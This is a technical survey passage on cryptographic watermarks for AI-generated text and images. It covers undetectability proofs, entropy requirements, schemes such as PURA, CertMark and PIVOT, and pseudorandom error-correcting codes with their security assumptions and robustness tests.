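If a sampler is distortion-free with truly random numbers, the usual reduction shows that it is computationally distortion-free when a PRF supplies the numbers instead. Many papers skip this step by treating the PRF as a random function, and then state that the watermarked and original distributions are exactly equal. No similar reduction extends the guarantee from one response to many.

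The choice between "yes" and "no" shows the gap. Suppose the same context always yields the same u's, and an adversary sends the same prompt ten times. The marked model gives the same answer ten times. The original model gives ten equal answers with probability

0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 per cent of the time. An adversary that answers "marked" whenever all ten agree has an advantage of 0.97, and it needs only ten short queries and no key. It has not broken the PRF. Averaged over keys, each of the ten answers is still "yes" with probability 0.7, so the sampler remains distortion-free. The answers have the right distribution one by one, but they are not independent.

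An adversary can make Aaronson's scheme reuse the same u's without repeating a whole prompt. The u's depend on the last few tokens, so two responses that contain the same phrase use the same u's for the next token. Christ and colleagues say that Aaronson's guarantee holds only while no two outputs share a passage of a certain length, and point out that a user who picks the prompts can force long shared passages.

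Ordinary users can notice the difference too. Pressing "regenerate" returns the same answer, and a program that samples twenty solutions for a majority vote gets twenty copies of one.

The same problem can arise within one response. If a model writes a long list of coin tosses and the last few tosses match an earlier sequence, the next toss will repeat as well, and the list may fall into a loop. Even a distortion-free sampler therefore needs a rule for repeated contexts.

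### The construction of Christ, Gunn and Zamir

Computing u = F(r, j) from a nonce r and the position j solves both problems if every response has its own r, but the detector must then recover r. If the nonce is a counter, the provider has to keep a global count and the detector has to try every value used so far. A random string needs no count, but it cannot appear openly in the text. Christ and colleagues therefore use the opening of the response as the nonce.

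The opening must be unpredictable enough that no two responses share it. Christ and colleagues measure this by empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to its actual output. A "yes" with probability 0.7 has 0.51 bits of empirical entropy, and a "no" with probability 0.3 has 1.74 bits. The probability-weighted average, 0.88 bits, is the ordinary entropy of the choice.

With each token written as bits, the sampler works as follows:

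1. It draws each bit with fresh randomness, exactly as the original model would, and keeps a running total of the empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, the security parameter, it stores everything written so far as r.
3. For every later bit, at position i, it computes u = F(r, i) and outputs 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.
4. If the response ends before the total reaches λ, the whole response stays unmarked.

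If λ = 128 and each choice is like the one between "yes" and "no", the sampler makes about 145 ordinary choices before it starts watermarking.

The detector has no record of where r ended, so it tries every possible opening of the text. For each one, it adds up the threshold sampler's usual scores for the remaining n bits and returns "true" if the sum exceeds n + λ√n. A wrong opening gives unrelated u's and a score near n. Christ and colleagues prove that a text of L bits written independently of the key triggers a false alarm with probability at most L·(4/5)^λ, plus a negligible term for the PRF.

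In a second version, the sampler restarts whenever enough new entropy has accumulated, and each marked stretch serves as the nonce for the next. The detector can then work from an excerpt, although it must try every start and end point. In both versions the detector needs one complete nonce with no changed bits, so editing can easily destroy the mark.

### The hybrid argument

The proof of undetectability is what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. It first compares the marked model with an intermediate model that nobody could build, then compares the intermediate model with the original.

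The intermediate model works like the marked one but takes its u's from a truly random function. An adversary that could tell the two models apart would break the PRF, by the usual reduction.

The last step is to compare the intermediate model with the original on the t-th response, with all earlier responses and the new prompt fixed. Both models draw the opening r in the same way. If r differs from every earlier nonce, the intermediate model queries its random function only at new points, so it gets fresh uniform numbers and the rest of the response also has the original distribution. The two models can therefore differ only if r matches an earlier nonce.

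Such a match is improbable whatever the prompt. The sampler stops collecting only when the text so far has at least λ bits of empirical entropy, which means that the model, given the current prompt, would produce exactly that text with probability at most 2^(−λ). There are t − 1 earlier nonces, so the chance of a match is at most (t−1)·2^(−λ). Over q responses the chances add up to at most

q(q−1)/2 · 2^(−λ).

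For λ = 128 and 2⁴⁰ responses, about a trillion, this is 2⁻⁴⁹. The adversary's total advantage is at most 2⁻⁴⁹ plus whatever advantage it can gain against the PRF.

The argument depends on measuring entropy under the current prompt. If an adversary asked the model to repeat an earlier response word for word, the model would give each token a probability close to 1, so the entropy count would hardly move and the sampler would keep drawing ordinary tokens past the point where the old nonce ended. The same adversary would succeed against a sampler that used the first hundred tokens as its nonce.

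### How much entropy the detector needs

Undetectability holds for every response, but detection works only for responses with enough entropy. Christ and colleagues prove that the detector finds the mark, except with negligible probability, in any response of L bits whose empirical entropy is at least

(4/ln 2) · λ · √L.

Suppose the model gave a marked bit probability p of being 1. If the bit is a 1, the sampler must have drawn a u below p, so the bit's score, ln(1/u), is at least ln(1/p). For a uniform u, ln(1/u) is exponential with mean 1. This distribution is memoryless, so the amount by which the score exceeds ln(1/p) is also exponential with mean 1. A marked 1 therefore scores ln(1/p) more on average than an unmarked one, and the same holds for a 0 with 1 − p in place of p. Over the n bits after the nonce, the average excess adds up to ln 2 times their empirical entropy.

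The threshold is λ√n above the average for unmarked text, and the proof allows another λ√n for random variation, so the marked part needs (2/ln 2)·λ√n bits of entropy. The nonce uses at most 2λ bits, which the proof rounds up to another (2/ln 2)·λ√n. Together these give the stated bound of (4/ln 2)·λ√n. For the version that works from excerpts, the constant is 8/ln 2.

For λ = 128, the bound is about 739·√L bits of entropy. Even a text made entirely of fair coin flips, which has L bits of entropy, must be about 546,000 bits long, or 32,000 tokens of 17 bits each, before the theorem applies.

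Most of this length comes from using λ for two purposes. It sets the entropy of the nonce, where 128 is a sensible choice, but it also puts the detector's threshold at 128 standard deviations above the mean. In a text of 10,000 bits, or roughly 590 tokens, 10 standard deviations would be enough. By a standard tail bound, unrelated text scores that high with probability below 10⁻²⁰ for a given opening. Trying 10,000 openings raises this to at most 10⁻¹⁶ if the detector sets each threshold from the exact distribution. With that threshold, the detector would miss fewer than one marked text in 100,000 if the text had about 2,400 bits of entropy. That is still about four bits per token, so a predictable answer of this length could escape detection.

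Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy, whatever the response's length. The provider generates complete responses until a keyed hash of the text is b zeros, and the detector checks the hash. The false-alarm rate is 2^(−b), and each response takes 1 + 2^b runs of the model on average. With b = 10, one unmarked text in 1,024 would trigger a false alarm, and the provider would run the model about a thousand times per answer. In 2023 Christ and colleagues left open whether one scheme could combine this lower entropy requirement with negligible false alarms and reasonable speed.

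### Why predictable responses must stay unmarked

A better detector cannot remove the entropy requirement altogether. Suppose a watermark often marks responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy. The original model gives each such response a probability of at least 2^(−t), so there are at most 2^t of them. An adversary can send the same prompt repeatedly to estimate how often each of these responses occurs.

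A sound watermark must change these frequencies. Soundness keeps false alarms rare, so under a typical key the original model almost never produces text that the detector accepts, while the marked model often does. Some of the predictable responses must therefore be more frequent under that key than in the original model, and the adversary can see which. Christ and colleagues prove that a number of queries exponential in t is enough. Counting is easy for t = 10, where there are at most 1,024 responses, but infeasible for t = 128.

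Whether a response can be watermarked depends on the entropy of that response, not on the model's average entropy. Christ and colleagues illustrate this with a model that usually ends its answer at once. Suppose it gives an empty answer 99 per cent of the time and otherwise writes 100,000 random bits. Its average entropy exceeds 1,000 bits, yet any sound and undetectable watermark can mark at most about 1 per cent of its responses, because undetectability requires the empty answer to keep its frequency and soundness requires the detector not to flag it.

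### What recent schemes prove

Several papers from 2026 describe schemes that use distribution-preserving samplers to embed a message, such as a user's identifier. Their abstracts contain similar claims, but their theorems differ, and none of the schemes as tested has a proof of undetectability.

| Scheme | What the theorem establishes | A context recurs within a response | The same prompt returns under the same key |
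|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Undetectable | No effect, since u depends on nonce and position | A new nonce gives an independent answer |
| PURA | Computationally distortion-free | The sampler uses ordinary randomness for that token | The same tokens until the first step with ordinary randomness |
| CertMark | Distortion-free | The sampler adds the position to the PRF input | The same text for the same message |
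| PIVOT | Distortion-free for every message | No effect, since u depends on position | The same text for the same message, unless the seed changes |
| Black-box semantic watermark | Distortion-free | Does not arise, since the sampler selects whole outputs | New candidates, but the same preferences among them |

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a number U from the key and the last two tokens, shifts it by an amount that encodes part of the message, and uses the result to pick a token from a secretly ordered vocabulary. A uniform number stays uniform when shifted (wrapping around at 1), so the message doesn't change the token probabilities. If the last two tokens have already occurred in the same session, the sampler embeds nothing at that step.

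*PURA* claims exact preservation in its abstract, but its theorem is computational and covers a single run of the generator. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated contexts may make responses correlated, and they leave that case to future work. With a context of only two tokens, almost any two long responses will have some contexts in common. The correlations can also extend across users. Suppose the choice between "yes" and "no" carries one message bit, and two users with different bits reach it in the same context. Their shifted numbers lie exactly one half apart. The interval that produces "no" has length 0.3, which is shorter than the gap, so the two users can never both get "no". Under independent sampling, both would get "no" 9 per cent of the time.

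Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise PURA's texts, but its accuracy was 50.23 per cent, close to chance. The theorem predicts this result for texts seen one at a time. A test of undetectability would have to compare several responses to related prompts.

CertMark uses Aaronson's rule, with the message as part of the PRF input. When a context recurs within a response, the sampler replaces the message with the token's position, so no input repeats and the exact theorem holds. Batorski and colleagues state that the guarantee covers a single generation. They reuse one key in their experiments, so the same prompt and message always give the same text.

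Batorski and colleagues describe a remedy in their appendix that they did not test. The sampler adds a random nonce of r bits to every PRF input, and the detector tries all 2^r nonces. For N responses to prompts fixed in advance, they prove that the joint distribution differs from that of independent ordinary responses by at most N(N−1)/2^(r+1). This bounds any adversary's advantage in the idealised setting. Extending the proof to adaptive prompts looks easy, since the counting argument for repeated nonces does not depend on how the adversary chooses prompts.

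The search is the harder problem. With r = 32, the detector has to try 4.3 billion nonces for each candidate message, and the bound still reaches one half after 65,536 responses. Raising r to 128 would make the bound very small, but no detector could finish the search. Christ and colleagues avoid this trade-off because their nonce is part of the text, so the detector tries at most L openings however large λ is.

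*PIVOT* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) computes a number and a secret ordering of the vocabulary for each position in the text. The sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order if the message bit is 0 and in reverse order if it is 1, then uses the number to select a token. Reversing the order moves each token's interval but does not change its length, so every message gives exactly the same distribution of texts. Recurring contexts do not affect this result, because a position never recurs within a document.

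The theorem assumes an independent secret seed for every document, and Zhang and colleagues note that it does not describe the output under one particular seed. If a provider draws a new seed each time, different documents are also independent of each other. But the text does not contain its seed, so the provider must store all the seeds and try each one during detection, which multiplies both the work and the risk of false alarms.

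Zhang and colleagues also drew 5,000 tokens in each of 20 contexts and compared the frequencies with the model's exact probabilities. The distance between the two was about 0.04 to 0.05, which is sampling noise, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for a watermark that biases the probabilities. With a fixed seed, position and message, all 5,000 draws would have given the same token. The measurement therefore supports the theorem about fresh seeds but provides no evidence about reuse.

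*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) applies Aaronson's rule to complete outputs, mostly images. The provider generates N candidates for a prompt, and a neural network assigns each one a short code that describes its content. A PRF gives every code a secret score u. A code shared by n of the N candidates has probability n/N. The sampler picks the code with the largest u^(N/n) and returns a random candidate that has it. Averaged over keys, every candidate is equally likely to be returned, so the output is distortion-free. The provider needs no access to the model's internals.

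Repeating a prompt gives new candidates, so the answers vary even under one key, but the sampler is biased towards the same codes each time. Yossef and colleagues measured this effect rather than proving a bound on it. The FID between two sets of unmarked images was 4.64, and the FID between unmarked images and images marked under a fixed key was between 4.75 and 5.22. The variety of images per prompt fell by at most 1.3 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for Gaussian Shading.

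These small changes do not make the scheme undetectable. Its smallest version has only 16 codes, and an adversary who knows the network and the coding rule can count how often each code appears and compare the counts with the original model's.

Selecting among complete outputs also limits detection. The marked output is chosen from N ordinary ones, so the detector can accept it only if it accepts at least one of the N. The detection rate is therefore at most N times the false-alarm rate. With 32 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector finds at most 32 per cent of marked images. The repeated-generation scheme of Christ and colleagues has the same limit, so halving its false-alarm rate doubles the computation it needs. Yossef and colleagues avoid this limit by combining the scores of several images from one source.

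### Low-entropy outputs

How much the entropy requirement matters depends on the task. Batorski and colleagues let their detector return a piece of the message only if the probability of an error was at most 1 per cent. On 150-token texts from the model Qwen3.5-4B, a detector given only the text returned nothing for 8 per cent of the pieces in free text completion and 73 per cent in news summaries, where the source article leaves the model less choice. Giving the detector the prompt and the model as well reduced these figures to 1 and 39 per cent.

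In theory, a long text can make up for predictable tokens. The bound of Christ and colleagues grows with √L, so the entropy required per bit shrinks as the text gets longer. But their detector needs long unedited passages. Schemes that tolerate edits throughout the text use pseudorandom codes, and earlier versions needed much more entropy. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reports that they required a constant fraction of tokens to have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, unless one made strong assumptions about the model. For GPT-4's vocabulary, that logarithm is about 17 bits.

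Mazor and colleagues reduce the requirement to at least one bit of empirical entropy in each of a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch. Their scheme is undetectable, and when the text meets this requirement, the detector still finds the mark after random substitutions in any fixed fraction below one half of the tokens. The proof assumes that a standard problem about noisy linear equations is hard.

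The sampler assigns each token in the vocabulary a random bit and selects tokens so that the bits of the text tend to match a codeword. At each step, it draws two tokens independently from the model. If their bits differ, it outputs the token whose bit matches the codeword. If their bits are the same, it outputs one of the two at random. To anyone without the key, each codeword bit looks like a coin toss, so the sampler appears to choose at random between two ordinary draws, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

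A token with one bit of empirical entropy has probability at most one half, so the other draw is a different token at least half the time. Two different tokens have different bits half the time. The sampler can therefore choose the right bit in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the bit is right half the time by chance, so overall it is right at least 5/8 of the time. If only a tenth of the tokens have this much entropy and the others match only by chance, about 51 per cent of all bits match the codeword. This small excess over one half is enough if the text is long, because the code can correct an error rate just below one half.

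Mazor and colleagues' scheme can also handle random deletions, but only with a code that nobody has yet built or under an assumption about the pattern of errors that they consider unrealistic for natural language. They also show why low entropy limits any such scheme. If each token is equally likely to be either of two words, an attacker who can change half of the tokens can turn the text into any of about half of all possible sequences. Either at least one of those sequences escapes detection, or the detector accepts about half of all random sequences and is no longer sound.

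## Error-correcting codes whose output looks random

The text scheme of Mazor, Morgan and Pass relies on a codeword whose bits look like coin tosses to an outsider, but which the detector can recognise even after almost half of the bits have changed. It is not obvious that such codewords exist, because error correction relies on redundancy, which is a pattern an outsider can look for.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that it is easy to make strings that look random or strings that survive errors, but harder to get both properties together. An IND$-CPA-secure cipher produces random-looking strings, but a single wrong bit in the nonce ruins the decryption. Applying an error-correcting code to the ciphertext lets it survive errors, but anyone can check whether a string follows the rules of the code. Gaussian Shading avoids this by repeating the identifier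 before encryption, but its detector needs the nonce to decrypt, and the nonce is not protected by this repetition.

A pseudorandom code (PRC) corrects errors and produces output that looks random. It consists of a key generator, an encoder and a decoder. The decoder must recognise codewords after a stated class of errors and reject any string chosen independently of the key. The encoder's outputs must look like fresh random strings to anyone without the key, however many they request. This last condition is the IND$-CPA property, except that the encoder supplies its own randomness, so there are no nonces to track.

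A simple construction shows why it is hard to make a string that both looks random and tolerates errors. The string starts with ℓ random bits, and each further bit is computed by applying a PRF to the previous ℓ bits. The key holder can count how many bits match the PRF's output. For ℓ = 128 the string looks random, but each check involves 129 bits. If one bit in ten is wrong, all 129 are correct in only about one check in 800,000. For ℓ = 5, all six bits are correct in about half of the checks, but the PRF has only 32 possible inputs, so an outsider soon notices that the same five bits are always followed by the same sixth.

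### Secret parity checks

Christ and Gunn use rules that involve only a few bits, and keep the positions of those bits secret. Each rule is a parity check on t positions of the codeword, where the number of 1s must be even. Engineers have long used low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which consist of many such rules, to correct transmission errors. In the version of Christ and Gunn, all additions are XORs and the steps are as follows:

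1. To make a key, draw r parity checks, each on t random positions out of n. Write them as a matrix P with r rows and n columns, with t ones in each row.
2. Draw a random matrix G with n rows and g columns such that PG = 0. Every column of G then passes all the checks, and so does every sum of columns.
3. Draw a random string z of n bits, called the pad.
4. To encode, draw a fresh random string s of g bits and a noise string e in which each bit is 1 with a small probability η. Output x = Gs + e + z.
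5. To detect, add z to the received string and apply P. Since PG = 0, an unaltered codeword gives P(x + z) = Pe, so only the noise can make checks fail. Count the failures and report a mark if there are clearly fewer than r/2.

For example, let n = 6 and put the checks on positions 1, 2, 4; on 2, 3, 5; and on 1, 3, 6. The string 101110 passes all three. With the pad 011010 and no noise, the encoder outputs 110100. Suppose an edit flips the second bit, giving 100100. The detector adds the pad and gets 111110. The two checks that include position 2 fail and the third passes. A second error in one of the failed checks would make that check pass again.

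The noise protects the secret because, without it, all codewords would lie in a shifted copy of a g-dimensional space, and an outsider who collected slightly more than g of them would find a linear dependence. The random pad prevents false alarms, such as a string of n zeros passing every check under every key. With the pad, each check on a fixed string passes with probability 1/2, independently of the others, provided that the checks are linearly independent.

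### How noise weakens the checks

A check passes if an even number of its t bits are wrong. If each bit is wrong independently with probability p, this happens with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

If each bit of a codeword flips with probability p = 0.1 and each check involves three bits, the codeword passes a given check with probability 0.756. If we treat 10,000 checks as independent, an unrelated string passes about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50, while the corrupted codeword passes about 7,560.

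The detector receives only the content that the sampler made from the codeword, and the sampling adds further noise. In Christ and Gunn's text sampler, each codeword bit biases one binary choice toward its own value as far as the model's probabilities allow. If the model assigns probability 0.3 to a 1, the sampler outputs a 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1, and never when it is 0. The average probability of a 1 is still 0.3, but the output differs from the codeword bit 20 per cent of the time.

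With this further noise of 0.2, a bit is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and a three-bit check passes with probability 0.555. Over 10,000 checks, that is still about 553 more passes than expected by chance, or 11 standard deviations. Longer checks lose the signal much faster. The table gives the expected excess for 10,000 checks, in standard deviations, and the number of possible checks in a codeword of 16,384 bits.

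| Bits per check | Excess with noise 0.1 | Excess with further noise 0.2 | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 11 | 2³⁹ |
| 7 | 21 | 0.6 | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 1.2 | less than 0.001 | 2²¹⁹ |

The last column matters because an outsider can guess a check and test it on a collection of codewords. A wrong guess holds half the time, and a right one holds more often. Short checks make detection easy with the key but are easier for an outsider to find, while checks of 20 bits are well hidden but hardly help the detector. Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to log n, which keeps the excess large enough to detect at any constant error rate below one half and makes the number of possible checks grow faster than any polynomial.

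The detection threshold in the proof suits very long codewords better than codewords of practical length. The detector reports a mark if the fraction of failed checks is below ½ − r^(−1/4), where r is the number of checks. With 10,000 checks, that means fewer than 4,000 failures. The codeword with both kinds of noise fails about 4,450 checks, so this detector would miss it. A detector with a threshold of 4,700 would find it almost every time and would wrongly flag an unrelated string about once in a billion cases.

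### What the two assumptions hide

The proof that codewords look random uses two assumptions. One is learning parity with noise (LPN), the assumption that no efficient adversary who knows a random matrix A can tell As + e from a random string, where s is a secret random string and e is a noise string. Without the noise, anyone could tell them apart by solving linear equations, but no efficient method is known once a constant fraction of the equations are wrong.

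The proof needs an assumption beyond LPN because G is not quite a random matrix. Each secret check corresponds to t rows of G that add up to zero. Under the planted XOR assumption, no efficient adversary can tell a random matrix from one that contains a single hidden relation of this kind. The proof first uses this assumption to replace G with a truly random matrix. It then uses LPN to replace Gs + e with random bits, a change that no efficient adversary can detect even if it knows G.

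The code has r hidden relations, but the assumption covers only one. Christ and Gunn extend it to r relations with a sequence of matrices that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to r relations. An adversary who can tell the first matrix from the last with advantage ε must tell some two neighbouring matrices apart with advantage at least ε/r. A reduction can turn this into an attack on a single hidden relation by adding the other relations itself.

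The second assumption, planted XOR, has less history than LPN. Christ and Gunn originally let the number of columns grow in proportion to n, but an anonymous reviewer pointed to a theorem showing that the assumption is false in that case. They now use far fewer columns. They also give a proof that doesn't need planted XOR, because if G has only about log² n columns, it is statistically close to a random matrix despite the planted checks. But s is then very short, so LPN has to be hard even for adversaries whose running time is exponential in the square root of the length of s.

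Both proofs hold even if the adversary knows G and z. A provider could therefore publish them as an encoding key and keep only P secret, which makes the code public-key.

These assumptions are stronger than those behind the watermarks in the previous sections, which need only a PRF. The difference seems unavoidable. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) reports that two groups have shown that pseudorandom codes cannot be built from general tools such as public-key encryption or an ideal hash function in a black-box way, that is, using the tools only through their inputs and outputs. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that this impossibility result applies to codes that tolerate a constant error rate.

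### The image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song

Gunn and colleagues take the signs of an image's latent from a codeword. The reduction is the same as for Gaussian Shading, with the codeword replacing the ciphertext. It covers any number of images under one fixed key because the encoder draws new s and e for each image.

Their key generator builds the checks and the matrix together. It starts with some random rows, makes each later row the sum of t − 1 earlier ones, and then shuffles all the rows. With three-bit checks and a 512-bit message, their formulas give about 15,800 checks and a noise rate of 1.8 per cent.

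Because inversion errors mostly change the signs of coordinates near zero, the detector gives each recovered sign a confidence between −1 and 1. In the default setting, a recovered value of 2 gets a confidence of about 0.70 and a value of 0.1 gets about 0.04, before a small correction for the encoder's noise. The detector multiplies the confidences of the three coordinates in a check to measure the evidence that the check holds. The provider chooses a maximum false-alarm rate F, and Gunn and colleagues prove that the detector's false-alarm rate is at most F for any image made independently of the key. The proof requires no assumption about LPN or inversion errors.

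They tested the scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1. With prompts from the COCO image collection, the FID was 76.6 for marked images and 76.4 for unmarked ones, with standard errors of about 0.3. With a set of prompts from Stable Diffusion users, the FID was 63.7 for marked images and 63.5 for unmarked ones. The scheme was the only one of nine watermarks that stayed within three standard errors of the unmarked model on both sets of prompts and all three quality measures.

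Gaussian Shading scored 77.9 and 69.9 in the same tests, although Yang and colleagues had found that it left FID unchanged. Gunn and colleagues explain that the published code for the earlier measurement appears to draw a new key for every image, whereas they used one key for all images. The fixed key also made images for the same prompt more alike. On a scale where higher values mean more variety, Gaussian Shading scored 0.650, the unmarked model 0.757 and the new watermark 0.759.

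Gunn and colleagues then trained a neural network, ResNet18, on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It eventually classified all its training images correctly but only 50 per cent of new images, so it had memorised the examples without learning the watermark. The same network learned to recognise every other watermark they tried, even when the key for each image was picked at random from a set of ten.

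The classifier's failure is weak evidence about security against an adversary who knows how the scheme works. Any two of the three bits in a check are independent, so the pattern appears only when the right three signs out of 16,384 are multiplied together. A network that learns by small improvements gains nothing from finding two of them. But someone who tries out the possible checks can find one, and Gunn and colleagues warn that three-bit checks do not guarantee undetectability against a motivated adversary. Their parameters also do not strictly meet the conditions of the proof. They recommend seven bits per check for cryptographic security and report that the detector still works at seven on unaltered images, but they chose three because the mark then survives more damage.

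With three bits, the detector found every unaltered image at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 20 visibly blurred them and reduced the detection rate to 94 per cent. The decoder could recover 512 message bits after moderate damage and about 2,500 from unaltered images.

### A code that carries the nonce

*Gaussian Shading++* uses a pseudorandom code only to embed each image's nonce in the image itself, so the provider doesn't have to store it. A stream cipher protects the rest of the watermark.

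Half of the latent, or 8,192 coordinates, takes its signs from a codeword that encodes a random seed. The other half contains a 256-bit identifier, repeated 32 times and XORed with a keystream. The sampler computes the keystream from a hash of the seed and a fixed secret key k, so the complete string of signs is

(G · seed + e) ‖ (PRG(H(seed ‖ k)) + repeated identifier),

where ‖ joins two strings. The detector decodes the seed first, computes the keystream and then reads the identifier. Christ and Gunn had already proposed this layout as a general way to encode long messages, with any ordinary error-correcting code in the second part.

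The Gaussian Shading group proves IND$-CPA security by a hybrid argument with four versions of the string:

- H₀ is the real string.
- H₁ replaces the output of the hash with a random string. The proof treats the hash as a public random function, so an adversary could notice the change only by querying it at an input that contains k, which it would have to guess.
- H₂ also replaces the codeword with random bits. Noticing this would break the pseudorandom code.
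- H₃ also replaces the keystream with random bits. Noticing this would break the generator. XORing an identifier with random bits gives random bits, so H₃ is uniformly random.

The order of the steps matters because the seed appears in both parts of H₀. The code's security applies only when the adversary cannot see the codeword's seed anywhere else, and the first step removes the seed from the second part.

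The proof leaves out a term for the chance that two images draw the same seed. When they do, the hash gives both the same keystream, whereas H₁ uses a new random string for each image. As with the nonces for text, the chance of a repeat is negligible for 128-bit seeds, but the group's experiments used 32-bit seeds, for which a repeat is more likely than not after about 77,000 images. Two images with the same seed and identifier share all 8,192 signs in the second part. The group's statistical tests used 80,000 latents with a fixed identifier, so with 32-bit seeds they probably included such a pair. The tests measured the overall distribution of the coordinates and could not have detected it.

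*Gaussian Shading++* also argues that the encoding of Gunn and colleagues cannot rely on the proof for pseudorandom codes, because it combines a random string with a fixed message and some fixed test bits. But a fixed message only adds the same vector to every codeword, and the secret pad hides that vector. This leaves an LPN problem whose secret is the random string. The real weakness is that this string is short, at only 39 bits with three-bit checks, and a 32-bit seed is no better.

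The group supports its criticism with a normality test that gave a p-value of 0.07 for the watermark of Gunn and colleagues and 0.65 for its own. A perfect Gaussian sampler would produce a p-value of 0.07 or less in 7 per cent of tests, so the first result is very weak evidence of a flaw.

The robustness comparison is more informative. Stable Diffusion's user-set guidance scale controls how closely an image follows its prompt. The detector has no access to this setting, so it inverts the image using an assumed value. The group generated 500 images at each of several settings and always used 3 for the inversion. The table shows the percentage of watermarked images that each scheme detected at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

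| Guidance scale | Scheme | Unaltered | JPEG | Blur | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gunn and colleagues | 100 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| 3 | *Gaussian Shading++* | 100 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 9 | Gunn and colleagues | 100 | 89.8 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| 9 | *Gaussian Shading++* | 100 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 84.8 |
| 15 | Gunn and colleagues | 99.4 | 74.6 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 15 | *Gaussian Shading++* | 99.6 | 83.8 | 78.2 | 53.6 |

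A mismatch hardly matters for unaltered images, but it uses up error tolerance that the detector needs after blurring or compression. *Gaussian Shading++* attributes its lead to confidence-weighted decoding. This cannot be the main reason, since Gunn and colleagues also weight signs by confidence, and removing the weighting from *Gaussian Shading++* lowered its detection rates by less than one percentage point in most tests. The lead more likely comes from its pseudorandom code carrying only 32 bits instead of 256, and Gunn and colleagues note that longer messages make the code less robust.

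The seed is also the scheme's weak point, because a detector that decodes it wrongly computes an unrelated keystream and cannot read the identifier, even if most of the identifier's signs are intact. When the group replaced the pseudorandom code with a conventional one, detection after blurring fell from 97.4 to 0.8 per cent.

### Codes without short checks

Every code based on short parity checks has limited security because an adversary can search for the checks. If each check involves about log n bits, the adversary can try every possible check in about n^(log n) steps. This quasipolynomial attack is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm but much faster than an exponential one. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that the next codes, by Golowich and Moitra and by Ghentiyala and Guruswami, hide structures of the same size and have the same weakness. They also prove that a similar attack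 works whenever one bit of the codeword is a noise-tolerant function of random bits elsewhere in it, because any such function correlates with the parity of some small set of those bits.

Their alternative starts with an ordinary code with no short checks, such as a Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. The secret key is a random reordering of the n positions and, for each position, a random relabelling of the symbols. The encoder picks a random codeword, scrambles it with the key and adds noise. The detector undoes the scrambling and runs the usual decoder. The number of positions in the shortest linear relation among the symbols now grows like a power of n, so searching for one would take far longer.

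No standard assumption implies that the result looks random, so Christ, Golowich and colleagues state it as the permuted codes conjecture. As evidence, they derive it from an earlier conjecture about private database searches, and they prove that about log n codewords over a small alphabet look random even to an adversary with unlimited computing time. That theorem does not cover the large-alphabet Reed–Solomon codes in their main construction.

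They also show that all three kinds of scrambling are necessary in general. If the encoder left out the relabelling, an adversary could line up several codewords and look for a low-degree polynomial equation that the symbols satisfy at every position. Wherever there is no noise, the symbols are values of a few low-degree polynomials, so they satisfy equations of much lower degree than random symbols would. For a suitable degree, an equation therefore exists for the codewords but not for random strings, even if the positions are reordered.

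### Insertions and deletions

Parity checks work poorly on edited text because one deleted bit shifts all the later ones, so most checks then use the wrong positions. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each bit of a codeword with a random block whose majority equals that bit. In a random block of T bits, one value typically outnumbers the other by around √T, so most majorities stay the same after a small shift.

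The permuted codes conjecture implies a stronger result, a binary code that tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the worst possible places, even if the attacker knows the key. The corresponding text watermark needs only a constant amount of entropy per token, but the fraction of edits that the proof covers scales with roughly the seventh power of that amount, so halving the entropy reduces the fraction by a factor of about 128. The encoder needs the secret permutations, so the encoding key cannot be public.

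Huang and colleagues build public-key codes that tolerate edits from the older parity-check codes. Their main tool is a known random procedure that stretches a string. It copies a bit, then tosses a coin to decide whether to copy that bit again or move to the next one. If two strings differ by k edits, their stretched versions differ, with constant probability, in only about k² positions. The encoder runs this procedure backwards on a parity-check codeword to get a shorter string. The detector stretches the string it receives and applies the usual parity checks.

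A codeword is usually not a correctly stretched string, since bits that should be copies of each other may differ. The encoder repairs these conflicts by changing up to a quarter of the bits, so the underlying code must tolerate a larger fraction of changed bits than that. Each bit of the shorter string comes from a different bit of the codeword, so the shorter string looks random if the codeword does. The coin tosses can therefore be public. The proof covers only a fraction of edits that shrinks with the codeword length n as 1/n^γ, for any chosen γ > 0.

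### McEliece-type assumptions

In *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions*, Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026) construct codes that have a public encoding key and are plausibly secure even against attacks that run for much longer than quasipolynomial time. McEliece's encryption scheme publishes a scrambled matrix for a code that only the key holder can decode, and they do the same with a family derived from Reed–Solomon codes. Reordering the positions was not enough, because a polynomial-time test could tell the resulting matrix from a random one, so they also multiply it by a sparse invertible matrix. Their evidence that this works is heuristic.

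| Construction | Errors the proof covers | Public encoding key | Known or expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Any constant fraction of substitutions below 1/2 | Yes | Quasipolynomial attack |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Some constant fraction of edits | No | Plausibly subexponential |
| Huang and colleagues | A shrinking fraction of edits | Yes | That of the underlying code |
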